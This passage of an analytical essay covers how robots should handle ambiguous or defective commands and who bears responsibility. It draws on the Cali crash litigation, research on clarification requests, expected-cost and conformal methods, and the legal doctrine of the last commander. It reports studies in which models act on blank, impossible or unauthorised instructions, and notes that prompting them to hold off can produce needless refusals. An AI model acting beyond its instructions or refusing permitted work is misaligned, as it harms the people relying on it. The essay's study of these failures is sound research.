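American sued Jeppesen and Honeywell, which made the flight computer, to recover part of the $300 million that it and its insurers had already paid to victims and families. A federal judge had ruled in 1997 that no reasonable jury could blame anyone except the crew, but an appeals court rejected that ruling and said a jury must decide. The trial lasted nine weeks, according to CBS News' *Jury*. The computer companies argued that the pilots could have reached the beacon's code properly and had made an error.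 The jury found American 75 per cent responsible, Jeppesen 17 per cent and Honeywell 8 per cent, and said that the two companies had produced a defective product.

Flight International gave the same percentages and reported that American accepted that its crew's mistakes were mainly to blame. The airline also accused the two companies of knowing about the defect for years without fixing or disclosing it. If damages had followed the percentages, the companies would have owed about $75 million between them, but the court left the amounts to later hearings.

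The jury's verdict fits the point about defaults, although its percentages are a judgement about fault rather than a measurement of causes. The pilot made the last selection, but the people who decided what the letter R would retrieve had already made part of that choice for him.

### Settling in advance what a robot may decide

If authorisation can come in advance, somebody has to decide how far it extends. Gillespie's concept of authorised power sets that limit for each node of a system. In *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*, he arranges the nodes in a hierarchy adapted from one that engineers devised for military command structures. A human team leader is at the top, followed by the screens and controls, a manager that shares out the work, managers for individual tasks, and finally the people, machines and computers that carry out those tasks. Each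 node takes its instructions from exactly one node on the level above, so it can always refer a doubtful choice to that node.

A node that receives a task first checks that the task is within its authorised power. It works out several plans, predicts what each would lead to and ranks them. Before it acts on the best plan, it checks again that it has the authority. If it does not, it tries another. If it may not carry out any of them, it informs its superior and adopts a fail-safe plan, which its designers chose as the safest action when nothing else is allowed. A machine-learning program may contribute a plan, but the node applies the same checks to it. This lets the designers set firm limits on what the node does even when they cannot predict what plan the program will produce.

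Suppose the care home lets its robot move crockery but not medicine. A nurse tells it to clear the table by the window, and it takes the plates because it may not touch the tablets. If the nurse wanted the tablets put away, the robot has made a harmless mistake. If the home had allowed it to move both, the robot would have two permitted plans and carry out whichever ranked higher, perhaps the wrong one. Authorised power limits how much damage a guess can do, but it does not stop the robot from guessing. To prevent guessing, the home would also need a rule that the robot must ask when its permitted plans differ in ways that matter to the nurse or the residents.

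Gillespie says this design still needs considerable research. Setting the limits may be the hardest part. If they are too tight, the team leader will have to answer too many questions.

### Objections to asking

Ordinary speech leaves most things out. "Put the kettle on" does not mention water, and a robot that treated every omission as a defect would never finish the task. Only the choices that matter need settling, but a robot needs a good deal of knowledge about people and their circumstances to tell which ones those are. The pilot's R was an ordinary abbreviation, copied from the chart in front of him, and nothing about the letter itself showed that it would matter so much.

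Constant questions also wear people down, and they may start agreeing without reading. The Cali pilot was under time pressure, not worn out by questions, but his quick acceptance of the top entry shows how little protection a confirmation gives when the person confirming is overloaded. One remedy is to ask only about serious effects, as the argument already requires. Another is Gillespie's design, in which the interface handles routine matters automatically and, when it detects signs of overload such as slow responses, shows the team leader ways to reduce the workload. This would reduce the number of questions, though a rare and important one can still arrive at a bad moment.

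In an emergency there may be no time to ask. The recording from Flight 965 ended about twelve seconds after the first ground warning. The first officer responded within two seconds, with full power and a steep climb. But the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that the crew had raised to descend faster, stayed up, because pushing the throttles forward in flight did not lower them on the 757. The aircraft was carrying out a new command to climb and an older, conflicting one to descend. The NTSB calculated that if the crew had lowered the speedbrakes one second into the climb, the aircraft could have passed 150 feet above the point where it struck, and might have cleared the mountain.

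Asking a question would have been useless in those twelve seconds. The only way to help was to decide beforehand which command should prevail. Both investigating bodies wanted the US aviation regulator to require automatic retraction in new airliner designs and to study it for existing ones. Boeing's engineers warned that on the 757 it could make the nose drop and then swing up too far when the pilot corrected it. Engineers can test for such problems on the ground, which is a good reason to ask there which command should prevail. Deciding beforehand also works for lost links, if the commander has ordered what the robot should do when it cannot reach her. It fails in situations that nobody foresaw, where the robot has only its fail-safe plan.

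Waiting is also an act, one that can do harm and that the commander may not have authorised. Speedy damaged nothing while it circled the selenium, but the men needed the selenium to survive. An aircraft cannot stop to wait for an answer, and the Cali crew kept descending while they asked each other where they were. The investigators listed the crew's failure to break off the approach among the probable causes.

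"Hold off" must therefore mean doing whatever is least likely to cause harm until the answer comes. A warehouse robot should normally stand still, but an airliner lost among mountains should climb. Sometimes every option is dangerous, including the fail-safe plan. The argument from authorisation cannot settle those cases, because the robot has to compare the risk of waiting with the risk of acting wrongly. Numerical rules for deciding when to ask are meant for making that comparison.

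### Questions about immoral orders

A question can also do harm through what it implies. Suppose a person tells a robot to punch "the student", and two students, Alice and Bob, are in the room. If the robot asks which one he means, it seems willing to punch at least one of them. Refusing to punch Alice afterwards does not remove the impression that it might have punched Bob. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) explains that listeners assume people ask only for information relevant to what happens next. The answer would be irrelevant if the robot were going to refuse either way, so listeners infer that it might obey.

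In earlier studies, people who watched such an exchange were more inclined to think that the robot would find the act permissible. More worryingly, they also rated the act itself as more permissible. The problem arose because existing systems asked for clarification as soon as they detected an ambiguity, and considered whether the act was allowed only after the person answered.

Jackson and Williams reversed the order. Their program takes every likely reading of a command and simulates it in a copy of the robot's model of the world, recording whether the act would be permissible and feasible and, if not, why. What happens next depends on how many readings survive:

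- If none do, the robot explains why it cannot carry out any of them.
- If one does, the robot announces that it assumes this is what the person meant, and begins.
- If several do, the robot asks the person to choose, but mentions only those.

In a simulated demonstration, the robot was not allowed to fetch a fragile vase. When it was told to "get the vase" and there was also a plastic one, it said it would get the plastic vase and explained why it could not get the fragile one. When it was told to destroy "the notebook" and there were two, it refused to destroy either.

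In a test of the refusals, 80 people in the United States each watched one of two short videos. In both, a man alone in an office asks a robot to steal "the cash box". In one video the robot asks whether he means the green box or the red one, and in the other it explains that it cannot steal either because stealing is forbidden. Viewers of the refusal rated the robot as more intelligent and its response as more appropriate. They were also less likely to think the robot would regard the theft as permissible, and less inclined to call it permissible themselves.

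Jackson and Williams report the strength of each result as a Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit the predicted difference than no difference. It was about 12,900 for what viewers believed about the robot's own standards, which is overwhelming evidence, and 18.7 for viewers' own moral judgement, which is strong evidence. The experiment used a single scripted scene, and no participant gave the order. The robot replied in every video, so the experiment cannot show whether the question weakened people's disapproval of theft or the refusal strengthened it. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that either is possible.

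Their remedy improves the rule on defective commands by changing the order of the tests. A robot should check whether each reading of a command is permissible before it asks which one the commander meant. The care home could treat authority in the same way. If the visitor says "clear the table by the window", the robot can first establish that he may order it to move plates but not tablets, then leave the tablets out when it asks what he meant.

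But when only one reading is left, the robot is guessing again. It picks the plastic vase because it isn't allowed to fetch the fragile one, not because it has evidence of what the person wants. The person might want a third vase that the robot cannot see. Jackson and Williams accept this risk because the robot has already checked that the act is permissible, and asking every time would slow down people who mean no harm. They allow that the robot should wait for confirmation where a wrong assumption could be very costly or damaging. That exception covers fetching a resident's medicine, but hardly a vase.

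## How a robot can decide when to ask

Whether a mistake would be costly enough to justify a question is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the probability that the robot's leading interpretation of a command is right, L the loss if the robot acts on that interpretation and it is wrong, and c the cost of asking. A robot that acts has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. A robot that asks pays c, whatever the commander meant. It should therefore ask when

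(1 − p) × L > c

In the care home, suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.9 to one of the two tables by the window and 0.1 to the other, and the nurse's trouble in answering a question counts as a loss of 1. If the more likely table is the one with the tablets, a mistake could make a resident miss her two o'clock dose. Suppose the home considers a missed dose 200 times as bad as a question. The expected loss from acting is then 0.1 × 200 = 20, which is more than 1, so the robot should ask.

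If the likelier table is the one with the plates, a mistake is much less serious. The robot takes plates to the kitchen, and the nurse has to tell it again that she wanted the tablets put away. With a loss of 5, the expected loss from acting is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. That is less than the loss from asking, so the robot should clear the plates.

The nurse's words and the robot's confidence are the same in both cases, but the confidence the robot needs before it acts, 1 − c/L, is 99.5 per cent for the tablets and only 80 per cent for the plates. How precise a command must be therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The home can also reduce the number of questions by making mistakes less harmful. If the robot left the tablets on a tray beside the nurse for a few minutes before locking them away, she could correct it in time, and L would fall.

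### Setting the costs

No measurement will show that a missed dose is 200 times as bad as a question. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, treats such numbers as statements of what the robot's operator prefers, not as estimates. CATWAY is a program that decides whether a robot controlled by a language model should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. Its "unsafe" category includes instructions from people without the authority to give them, as well as instructions that break a safety rule. These are the losses that Derner assigned:

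| Robot's action | Clear instruction | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The program estimates the probability of each condition, multiplies it by the loss in that column and adds up each row. It then chooses the action with the smallest total. If an instruction is 90 per cent likely to be clear and 10 per cent likely to be ambiguous, executing it has an expected loss of 0.5, asking 0.9 and refusing 3.9, so the robot executes it. If the remaining 10 per cent is instead the chance that the instruction is unsafe, executing it has an expected loss of 2, asking 1.1 and refusing 3.6, so the robot asks.

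With these losses, the robot needs to be more than 83 per cent sure that an instruction is clear if the only alternative is ambiguity, and about 95 per cent sure if the only alternative is danger. An operator can change these thresholds by changing the losses, without retraining anything.

A question about an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 2 in the table, twice that of a question about a clear one, because a person who insists may get the robot to carry it out. The simpler rule leaves out this risk by assuming that the answer always leads to the right action. If the robot will still do the wrong thing with probability r after the answer, the full penalty for asking is c + rL, and the robot should ask only when (1 − p − r) × L > c. With the tablets and r = 0.02, the penalty rises from 1 to 5, still well below the expected loss of 20 from acting without asking. But if answers are wrong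 as often as the robot's own guesses, asking wastes the nurse's time.

The wording of the question affects both c and r. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, point out that questions people find hard to answer can bring wrong or uncertain replies, which lead to more questions. Their program therefore bases its questions on both how easily a person could answer them and how well the answers would separate the candidate objects. It identified the right object 88.5 per cent of the time on 120 scenes.

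### Turning doubtful probabilities into a list

The rule also needs a value of p that is at least roughly accurate. A robot's probabilities are calibrated if the interpretations to which it gives a probability of 0.9 are right 90 per cent of the time, and likewise for other values. Language models are often overconfident. If the robot's 0.9 for the plates should have been 0.7, the expected loss from acting is 1.5, and it should have asked.

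Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that produces a list of options that contains the right one with a frequency chosen in advance, even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to robots that plan with language models, in a method called KnowNo.

In KnowNo, a language model receives the instruction and a description of the scene and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option.

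Before anyone uses the robot, people collect a set of calibration tasks and label the right option in each. Each task's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. Suppose there are 19 calibration tasks and the owner will accept a 10 per cent error rate. The program then takes the 18th smallest score, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.75, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

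A new command arrives, and the model gives three options probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. Two of them reach 0.25, so the robot asks the person to choose between them. If the probabilities had been 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, only the first option would have reached 0.25, and the robot would have acted on it.

The method works because, if the new task comes from the same source as the 19 calibration tasks, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are put in order. The chance that it is among the lowest 18 is therefore 18/20, or 90 per cent. When it is, the right option has a probability of at least 0.25 and stays on the list. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model gets high scores on the calibration tasks, which lowers the probability an option needs to stay on the list, so the robot asks more often.

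### What the guarantee covers

The 90 per cent is an average over similar tasks and over the sets of calibration tasks that people might have collected, so one particular set can give a lower rate. By Ren and colleagues' formula, about 1 in 100 sets of 19 tasks would leave the right option on the list 70 per cent of the time or less. In practice they used 400 tasks, and tightened the threshold until they could be 99 per cent confident that their own set would meet the target.

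An average error rate can hide a concentration of mistakes. Suppose a care home allows its robot to get 10 per cent of commands wrong. The robot gets four out of ninety commands about crockery wrong, and six out of ten about medicine. It has stayed within the limit, but it is too unreliable with medicine for the home to keep using it.

Conformal prediction does not take the size of the harm into account. If the model gives 0.80 to the table with the tablets and 0.15 to the table with the plates, only one option reaches 0.25, and the robot takes the tablets away without asking. The expected-cost rule would make it ask, since 0.2 × 200 = 40, but that rule relies on the model's probabilities, whereas conformal prediction can cope with bad ones. To allow for the greater harm, the home could calibrate separately for medicine and accept only a 1 per cent error rate. That would take at least 99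 labelled medicine tasks, because with fewer the formula requires a score beyond the last one on the list.

The method can also fail when the model doesn't list the meaning the nurse intended. The fifth option, "an option not listed here", gives some protection, since the robot can ask when that option remains alongside another. But the model may give it a low probability precisely when it has overlooked something. The robot then acts on a listed option that the nurse didn't mean, or offers her a choice that leaves out the right answer, as the Cali flight computer did.

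KnowNo's guarantee also stops holding when conditions change. A robot calibrated on weekday lunches may face different tables, staff and ways of speaking at a Sunday party. Derner makes this objection to conformal methods in general. Even when conditions stay the same, the guarantee assumes that the robot has an accurate description of the objects around it, that it can carry out the step it chooses and that people answer its questions faithfully.

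### KnowNo on real robots

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in an office kitchen, on a mobile robot with an arm. Some instructions were ambiguous in ways that mattered, such as telling the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there was a plastic bowl and a metal one. They compared KnowNo with a simpler method, which adds options in order of the model's confidence until their combined confidence passes a threshold. They tuned this method to choose correct plans as often as KnowNo.

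KnowNo and the simpler method each chose an acceptable plan 87 per cent of the time, against a target of 85. KnowNo asked for help in 67 per cent of cases and the simpler method in 81 per cent. A robot that never asked chose an acceptable plan only 62 per cent of the time. The robot using KnowNo completed fewer tasks, 76 per cent, because a good plan can still fail when the robot tries to carry it out.

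In another experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which were available to the model. With a target success rate of 75 per cent, KnowNo succeeded in 74 per cent of 50 trials, while a robot that never asked succeeded in 38 per cent. But KnowNo asked at least one question in 92 per cent of the trials. Across all the experiments, it asked for 10 to 24 per cent less help than the baselines.

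Many of these instructions were ambiguous, so the robot had reason to ask often, but it is a fault to ask just as often about clear ones. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, checked for this with 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions. One instruction in a pair might tell the robot to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug", while the other mentions only "a mug" in a kitchen that has a ceramic one and a glass one. They tested KnowNo, two other conformal methods and two simple baselines on four language models, the strongest of which was GPT-4.

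The conformal methods usually led the robot to ask about everything or nothing, and their lists of surviving options were about as long for clear instructions as for ambiguous ones. None of these methods reached 20 per cent on a measure of how well its list matched the options that were really open. In most cases, telling the model to label its best guess "certain" or "uncertain" gave more accurate results than the conformal methods.

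These models are old, but when Ivanova and colleagues repeated the test on KnowNo's own tasks, they got results close to the original ones, with 79 per cent success and questions in 80 per cent of cases. They attributed the difference to the tasks, since KnowNo's were short and had only three or four objects in each scene. The results do not contradict the mathematics, because a robot that asks about everything meets a guarantee on success as long as people answer correctly.

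### Planners that guess

Any test of when robots ask therefore needs two error rates, one for asking needlessly and one for wrongly going ahead. *Introspective Planning* (2024), which also used conformal prediction, reported both and called them "overask" and "overstep". Some later tests have measured only one.

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested six models that turn an image and an instruction into a plan for a robot. They took 1,250 images from robotics datasets and wrote 6,069 defective instructions for them. Some referred to missing objects, or to one of several similar objects without specifying which. Others were impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly held off on 39 per cent of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which is made specifically for robots, held off on 16.5 per cent,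 and the worst model on 9.2 per cent.

The models did best when an object was missing, holding off 41.3 per cent of the time on average. When an instruction could refer to several objects, they held off only 2.6 per cent of the time and otherwise picked one. The GPT 5.4 models held off less often the more they reasoned. Yeke and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning may have gone into finding ways around the problem.

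Some of these guesses would be right under the expected-cost rule, because a person may not mind which of several wooden blocks the robot moves. Derner left instructions about interchangeable tableware out of the CATWAY tests for this reason.

Yeke and colleagues then changed the prompt to present holding off as an acceptable response, and added an example of each kind of defect. On 1,000 of the instructions, the robotics model's rate rose from 18.2 to 93.6 per cent, and GPT 5.4 Mini's from 15.4 to 88.6 per cent. But a robot that refused every instruction would have scored 100 per cent, because every instruction was defective, so some of the improvement could be needless refusal. *VLN-NF* (2026) describes this danger in robots looking for objects that may not be there. Simply giving a robot the option to report "not found" can make it give up too early, so the paper proposes having it explore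 and gather evidence first. Looking around is often easier than asking a person, and it can raise p enough to make a question unnecessary.

### Testing the cost rule

CATWAY tests the expected-cost rule more directly, and its score counts both kinds of error. Derner fitted the program on 432 household instructions, then used it unchanged on other household instructions, instructions for a factory arm and a delivery robot, and a set of smart-home instructions written by other researchers. It ran on three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step, for a total of six configurations. The baselines were a prompt telling the model to choose between executing, asking and refusing, the same prompt with the table of losses added, and a model that only wrote the robot's plan.

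On the household instructions, CATWAY's average loss was 0.28 per instruction, while the baselines' ranged from 0.57 to 0.83. CATWAY was significantly better in all 18 comparisons. In the new settings, it was significantly better in only 9 of 18 comparisons for the two new robots and 10 of 18 for the smart homes, but it was never significantly worse. It executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions.

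The results are promising for the rule, but all the decisions were about written descriptions, and no robot carried them out. Derner also drew up the candidate designs after seeing test results, which may make the chosen one look better than it would on new instructions. The program needs eleven answers from the language model for each decision, while a simple prompt needs one.

A simpler version of the program shows how a robot can end up asking needlessly. It puts the same question to the model ten times and counts how often each condition comes up. Even if all ten answers are "clear", it must leave some probability for the other three conditions, since ten answers cannot rule them out. With the losses in the table, it then asks whenever it gives each of those three more than about 3.6 per cent, mainly because the loss for executing an unsafe instruction is so large. In two of the six configurations,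 this version never executed a clear instruction. Its average loss on the smart-home set in those configurations was 0.49, compared with 0.13 and 0.09 for the full program, which also has the model rate how ambiguous, infeasible and risky each instruction is.

### Robots that move whatever they are told

All these methods need a step where a program can compare interpretations before the robot moves. A vision-language-action model may not have one, because it turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six of these models in a simulated kitchen where a robot arm could do ten tasks. They ran each kind of instruction from the same 200 starting positions.

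When the instruction was blank, all six models moved the arm in every trial, and five of them completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5 to 94 per cent of trials. Two models also received impossible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Both always moved, and they completed some other task in 61 and 73 per cent of trials. With proper instructions, both succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, so the wording determined which task the robot did but not whether it did one.

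A robot that fails at an impossible task may still have tried to do it. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) compared eight models on matched pairs of tasks, one sound and one based on a false or impossible premise. The false premises reduced completion of the original task by 17.3 to 56.2 percentage points, depending on the model. But when a model succeeded at the sound task and failed at its counterpart, the arm often still headed for the same object along much the same path. A robot that does this can knock things over even though it doesn't complete the task. Adding an instruction to check the premises didn't reliably help, and some models did worse on sound tasks with it.

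Jang and colleagues also found that written warnings did not work. When they put "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction, none of the six models held still. Three completed more unrequested tasks than before. A fourth model's success rate on proper instructions fell from 75.5 to 1 per cent.

A check outside the model worked better. Before the arm moves, a program compares the movements the model plans for the instruction with those it plans for a blank one. If they are nearly the same, the words have made little difference, and the program keeps the arm still. In five of the six models, this check stopped the arm in at least 96 per cent of trials with blank or meaningless instructions and wrongly blocked no more than 5 per cent of proper ones. In the sixth, it blocked 22 per cent of proper instructions and let the arm move in 34 per cent of trials where the instruction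 was "xxx". An owner would therefore have to test the check on each model before relying on it. When the check stops the arm, the robot also doesn't ask anything, so the commander has to work out what was wrong.

Training can teach a model to stay still when an instruction is meaningless, but the model may still act on an instruction it can't carry out. Jang and colleagues retrained one model three times, replacing some instructions with blanks, random letters or sentences unrelated to any task, and pairing these with staying still. With blank or meaningless instructions, the retrained models never completed a task in 1,800 trials, though in two of the three versions the arm often drifted. When the instruction named an object that wasn't there, they always moved, and completed some task in 66 to 70 per cent of trials. They had learned only to recognise text that didn't look like an instruction.

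Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What?*, trained a model on examples closer to the real problem, pairing sound instructions with ones that mention objects or conditions absent from the scene. The model learned to detect the false premise, reply in words and suggest a plausible alternative. They report a 58.89 per cent improvement over the baselines in detecting false premises and a 27.89 per cent increase in successful responses to them. In a preprint three months earlier, they reported 97.56 and 50.78 per cent, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Neither pair of figures measures how often the model objects to a sound instruction, an error a householder would probably notice first.

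## The case for holding the last commander responsible

When a robot asks which table to clear, the person who answers makes the last choice that matters before it moves. The last-commander principle holds that person responsible for what follows, but each part of its key phrase, "issue the command authorising a specific activity", needs some interpretation.

### What the words cover

People can issue commands without speaking, as when a nurse taps "table two" on a screen or a soldier puts a gun in automatic mode. Answering a robot's question is also a command if the robot will act on the answer, but staying silent while a robot goes wrong is not.

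Authorising an act is narrower than issuing a command. The visitor who orders the robot to clear away a resident's tablets has no authority to permit it. Read literally, the principle then holds responsible whoever last had that authority, perhaps the nurse who switched the robot on that morning, and not the visitor. To avoid this result, the principle must also cover people who only claim authority.

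The phrase "specific activity" causes the most trouble. Suppose a manager tells the robot to keep the dining room tidy all week, and on Thursday it removes some tablets. If the activity is the week's tidying, the manager is the last commander for everything the robot does there, but if the activity is removing the tablets, nobody commanded it. One incident can also involve several activities. Suppose a nurse tells the robot to clear a table, and the cook then tells it to hurry. The cook is the last commander for its speed, and the nurse is the last commander for its choice of table. If the robot runs into someone while carrying the wrong tray, it therefore has two last commanders.

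The principle also leaves open whether anybody else is responsible. The weaker claim is that the last commander is responsible. The stronger claim is that she alone is responsible, which excuses her employer and the robot's maker. Damages are divided into shares, as in the Cali verdict, so a larger share for one party means a smaller one for the others. Blame need not be divided this way. If two nurses agree to hide a mistake, neither's blame is halved because the other took part. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024) makes a similar point about war, where many people and decisions lie behind any use of force and accountability can apply to each of them. The arguments for the principle need to be tested against both claims, because most of them support only the weaker one.

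### Robots cannot take the blame

One argument is that a robot cannot bear blame, so responsibility for what it does must lie with people. In *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a technical note from the US Army Research Laboratory, St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018) defend the premise that robots cannot bear blame. They argue that a robot might be able to tell right from wrong and explain its choices, but it does not care about them, so reward and punishment mean nothing to it. It is also hard to say which robot to blame, because the machine may be one of many identical copies, have received new software since the incident, or do much of its reasoning on servers shared with other robots.

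The premise seems right for present robots, but it places responsibility only on people in general. St Amant and colleagues illustrate this with a convoy of supply trucks, in which each crewed vehicle leads four or five driverless ones. Insurgents on the route are known to stop convoys and ambush them, so the trucks should halt only in an emergency. A young man steps into the road, and a driverless truck hits him. If the truck failed to detect him in ordinary conditions, the people who set up the operation are accountable. The designers of its sensors are also responsible if they did not tell the commander about the sensors' limits. St Amant and colleagues also include the people who design procedures and training. Singling out the last commander from all these people requires a further reason.

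### The last free and informed act

In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that courts choose among the many conditions of a harm by using distinctions that people already make in everyday life (Lipton, *Causation Outside the Law*, 1992). Under one of these distinctions, if one person creates an opportunity for harm and another freely, deliberately and knowingly exploits it, the second person normally counts as the cause. For example, if someone leaves a ladder against a wall and a burglar uses it to break in, the burglar counts as the cause of the burglary. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support for this principle in psychological experiments.

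English courts have adopted a version of this principle. In *Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man supplied a syringe of heroin to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that the supplier had not caused the death, because the victim had made his own choice. The *Field 2026 EWCA Crim 413 press summary* (Court of Appeal, 2026) restates the test that a later person's act breaks the chain of causation only if it is free, deliberate and informed.

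Applied to robots, the argument has three premises:

1. When several people contribute to a harm, the last free, deliberate and informed human act is the one that counts as its cause.
2. Nothing a robot does is a human act, so its behaviour cannot displace the command that set it going.
3. The last command is free, deliberate and informed.

It follows that the last commander is the responsible cause of what the robot does.

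The third premise is true of some commands and false of others. The Cali pilot chose freely but did not know that he had turned the aircraft towards Romeo. It can be hard to say how much a person must know. In *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), the Court of Appeal considered for a third time the case of a man who knowingly drank whisky without knowing that the friend who gave it to him wanted it to kill him. The trial judge had told the jury that the man's decision to drink was informed only if he knew of that purpose. A commander can similarly know what she ordered but not the fact that makes it dangerous.

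The first premise goes further than Hart and Honoré did. Their principle concerns a second person who intends to exploit the situation and is not acting in concert with the first. A nurse who sends away a resident's tablets by accident does not exploit anything, and the members of a military chain of command act in concert. The principle would relieve a robot's owner if a thief used the robot to steal silver, but it gives little reason to excuse everyone else when a commander makes a mistake. Hart and Honoré also held that people pick out the abnormal condition as the cause. A fire investigator blames the dropped cigarette, although the fire needed oxygen too. If an ordinary command leads to an injury because the robot's arm jammed, the jammed arm is the abnormal condition.

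*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in English criminal law, points out that courts often hold both earlier and later people responsible. If a police officer fires at a suspect and kills the person the suspect is using as a shield, the suspect remains responsible for the death, although the officer's shot may also be negligent. An attacker can also remain responsible for a death when a doctor treats the victim badly, and the doctor may be guilty as well.

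The article prefers a test from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. The more predictable the later person's behaviour is, the less it weakens the connection between the earlier act and the harm. In one case, a woman poured acid over her former lover, leaving him in constant pain with wounds that would not heal. He later sought euthanasia in Belgium, where doctors lawfully ended his life. Both decisions were deliberate and informed, but by Feinberg's test they do not relieve the attacker of responsibility, because her attack had left him with so little to live for. The jury did not convict her of murder, so the test does not predict every verdict.

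The test fits the Cali verdict. A hurried pilot can be expected to accept the top entry on a list, so his choice does not excuse the companies that put the wrong beacon there. The test can also be met to different degrees, so it is a better guide to shared responsibility than a rule based only on the last free act.

### Acting through an innocent agent

The criminal law has another way of attributing an act to someone who did not physically perform it. In *Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave the baby's nurse poison and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and a five-year-old child gave it to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder. The child was an innocent agent, someone who carries out another person's crime but is too young to be guilty or does not know the relevant facts.

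A robot seems to be an ideal innocent agent because it cannot be guilty of anything. If the angry nurse orders it to throw away a resident's tablets, she is as guilty as if she had thrown them away herself. This is the best argument for holding commanders responsible for harms they intend.

The doctrine is much less useful for accidents, because it lets a court attribute an act to somebody with a guilty mind, and a nurse who mixes up two table numbers does not have one. The guilty person also may not be the last commander. Suppose the manager wants to harm the resident and tells the nurse that the tablets are out of date. She believes him and orders the robot to throw them away. The nurse gave the last command, but she is an innocent agent too, and the manager committed the crime.

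### A clear answer and a reason to take care

The other arguments for the principle concern its consequences. An injured person should not have to reconstruct what happened inside a robot's software before she can find out who is responsible. If the robot keeps a log, she can use it to identify who gave the last command and when. Everyone also knows in advance that the last commander will be held responsible.

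A rule that always made the owner liable would be just as clear as one that made the last commander liable, and simpler to apply, since owners change less often than commanders. Clarity is a reason to have some rule in advance, but mainly a rule about legal liability, since no rule can make a person blameworthy. A rule based on who acted last also gives people a reason to arrange for someone else to act last. For example, a manager can make all the decisions about a risky job and have a junior press the button.

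Responsibility also gives the commander a reason to be careful. A nurse who knows she will have to answer for the tablets is more likely to look at the table before she gives the order. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, similarly expect that an officer who faces punishment for her robots' actions will work hard to make them behave.

Such pressure is useful only where the person can change the result. The nurse can choose her words, but she cannot inspect the robot's motors or retrain its language model. If the principle excused the manufacturer, it would remove the pressure from the people best placed to prevent motor or model failures.

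Holding the last commander responsible could also make commanders avoid robots that would do less harm than people. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the US defence institute DKI APCSS, argues that a commander does not stay innocent by refusing to use AI where it could reasonably reduce civilian harm, because she accepts avoidable harm for the sake of her own moral safety. A nurse who lifts a heavy resident by hand to avoid blame for a robot's mistakes may be doing the same.

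### Does certification discharge the designers?

The stronger claim, that only the last commander is responsible, needs an argument for excusing the designers. The UK Ministry of Defence offered one in the paragraph that contains the principle. It reasoned that, if the logic of the process for crewed aircraft still holds, the designers have met their responsibilities once the relevant authority certifies the system. Champagne and Tonkens describe a similar practice in the United States, where the operator alone is responsible once equipment is certified as fit for service.

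The ministry's claim has some merit, because designers cannot supervise every flight and a demanding independent inspection is good evidence that they did their work properly. But the ministry immediately added that clearance would consider only the safety and integrity of the aircraft, which removes most of the support for its claim. Clearance would establish, for example, that a weapon does not damage the aircraft on release, but would not cover how anyone uses the weapon. The safety case for an autonomous system would therefore have to address the additional risks.

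Certifying the release mechanism does not fulfil a duty about the choice of target. Likewise, an inspector who confirms that the care-home robot's arm will not crush anyone's fingers has not checked whether the robot will take away the wrong medicine.

The process was also largely hypothetical in 2011. The ministry reported in the same chapter that few unmanned aircraft had been built to any defined airworthiness standard and that most flew under limited clearances. Watchkeeper was the first British system fully certified to the standard of a crewed military aircraft.

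Even a thorough certificate describes a system at one time and depends on what its designers disclosed. The designers may learn of a defect years later, as American Airlines alleged the companies in the Cali case did. They then have a duty to warn users, which the earlier certification cannot have fulfilled. St Amant and colleagues similarly hold designers accountable for failing to tell a commander about a robot's limits.

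### Five cases in the care home

If designers can be responsible as well, a defender of the principle has to explain what the last commander contributes. That depends largely on whether the robot queries defective commands. Suppose first that the nurse points to the tablets on the table by the window and tells the robot to lock them in the trolley. It does so, and the resident misses her two o'clock dose. The nurse's command settled everything that mattered, so she is responsible for the missed dose, and the principle gives the right result. If a doctor had wrongly told her that the prescription had ended, she would have a good excuse and the doctor would bear some responsibility.

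Suppose the nurse now gives an equally clear order to take the plates from the other table, but the robot's gripper fails and a plate falls on a resident's foot. She is still the last commander, but none of her choices made the plate fall. The manufacturer is responsible if it made the gripper badly, and the home is responsible if it skipped servicing. The nurse is responsible only if she had reason to expect the failure, for example because she had seen the gripper slip that morning. She may still owe the resident an account of what happened. The principle therefore requires both that the command be properly constructed and that the robot carry it out.

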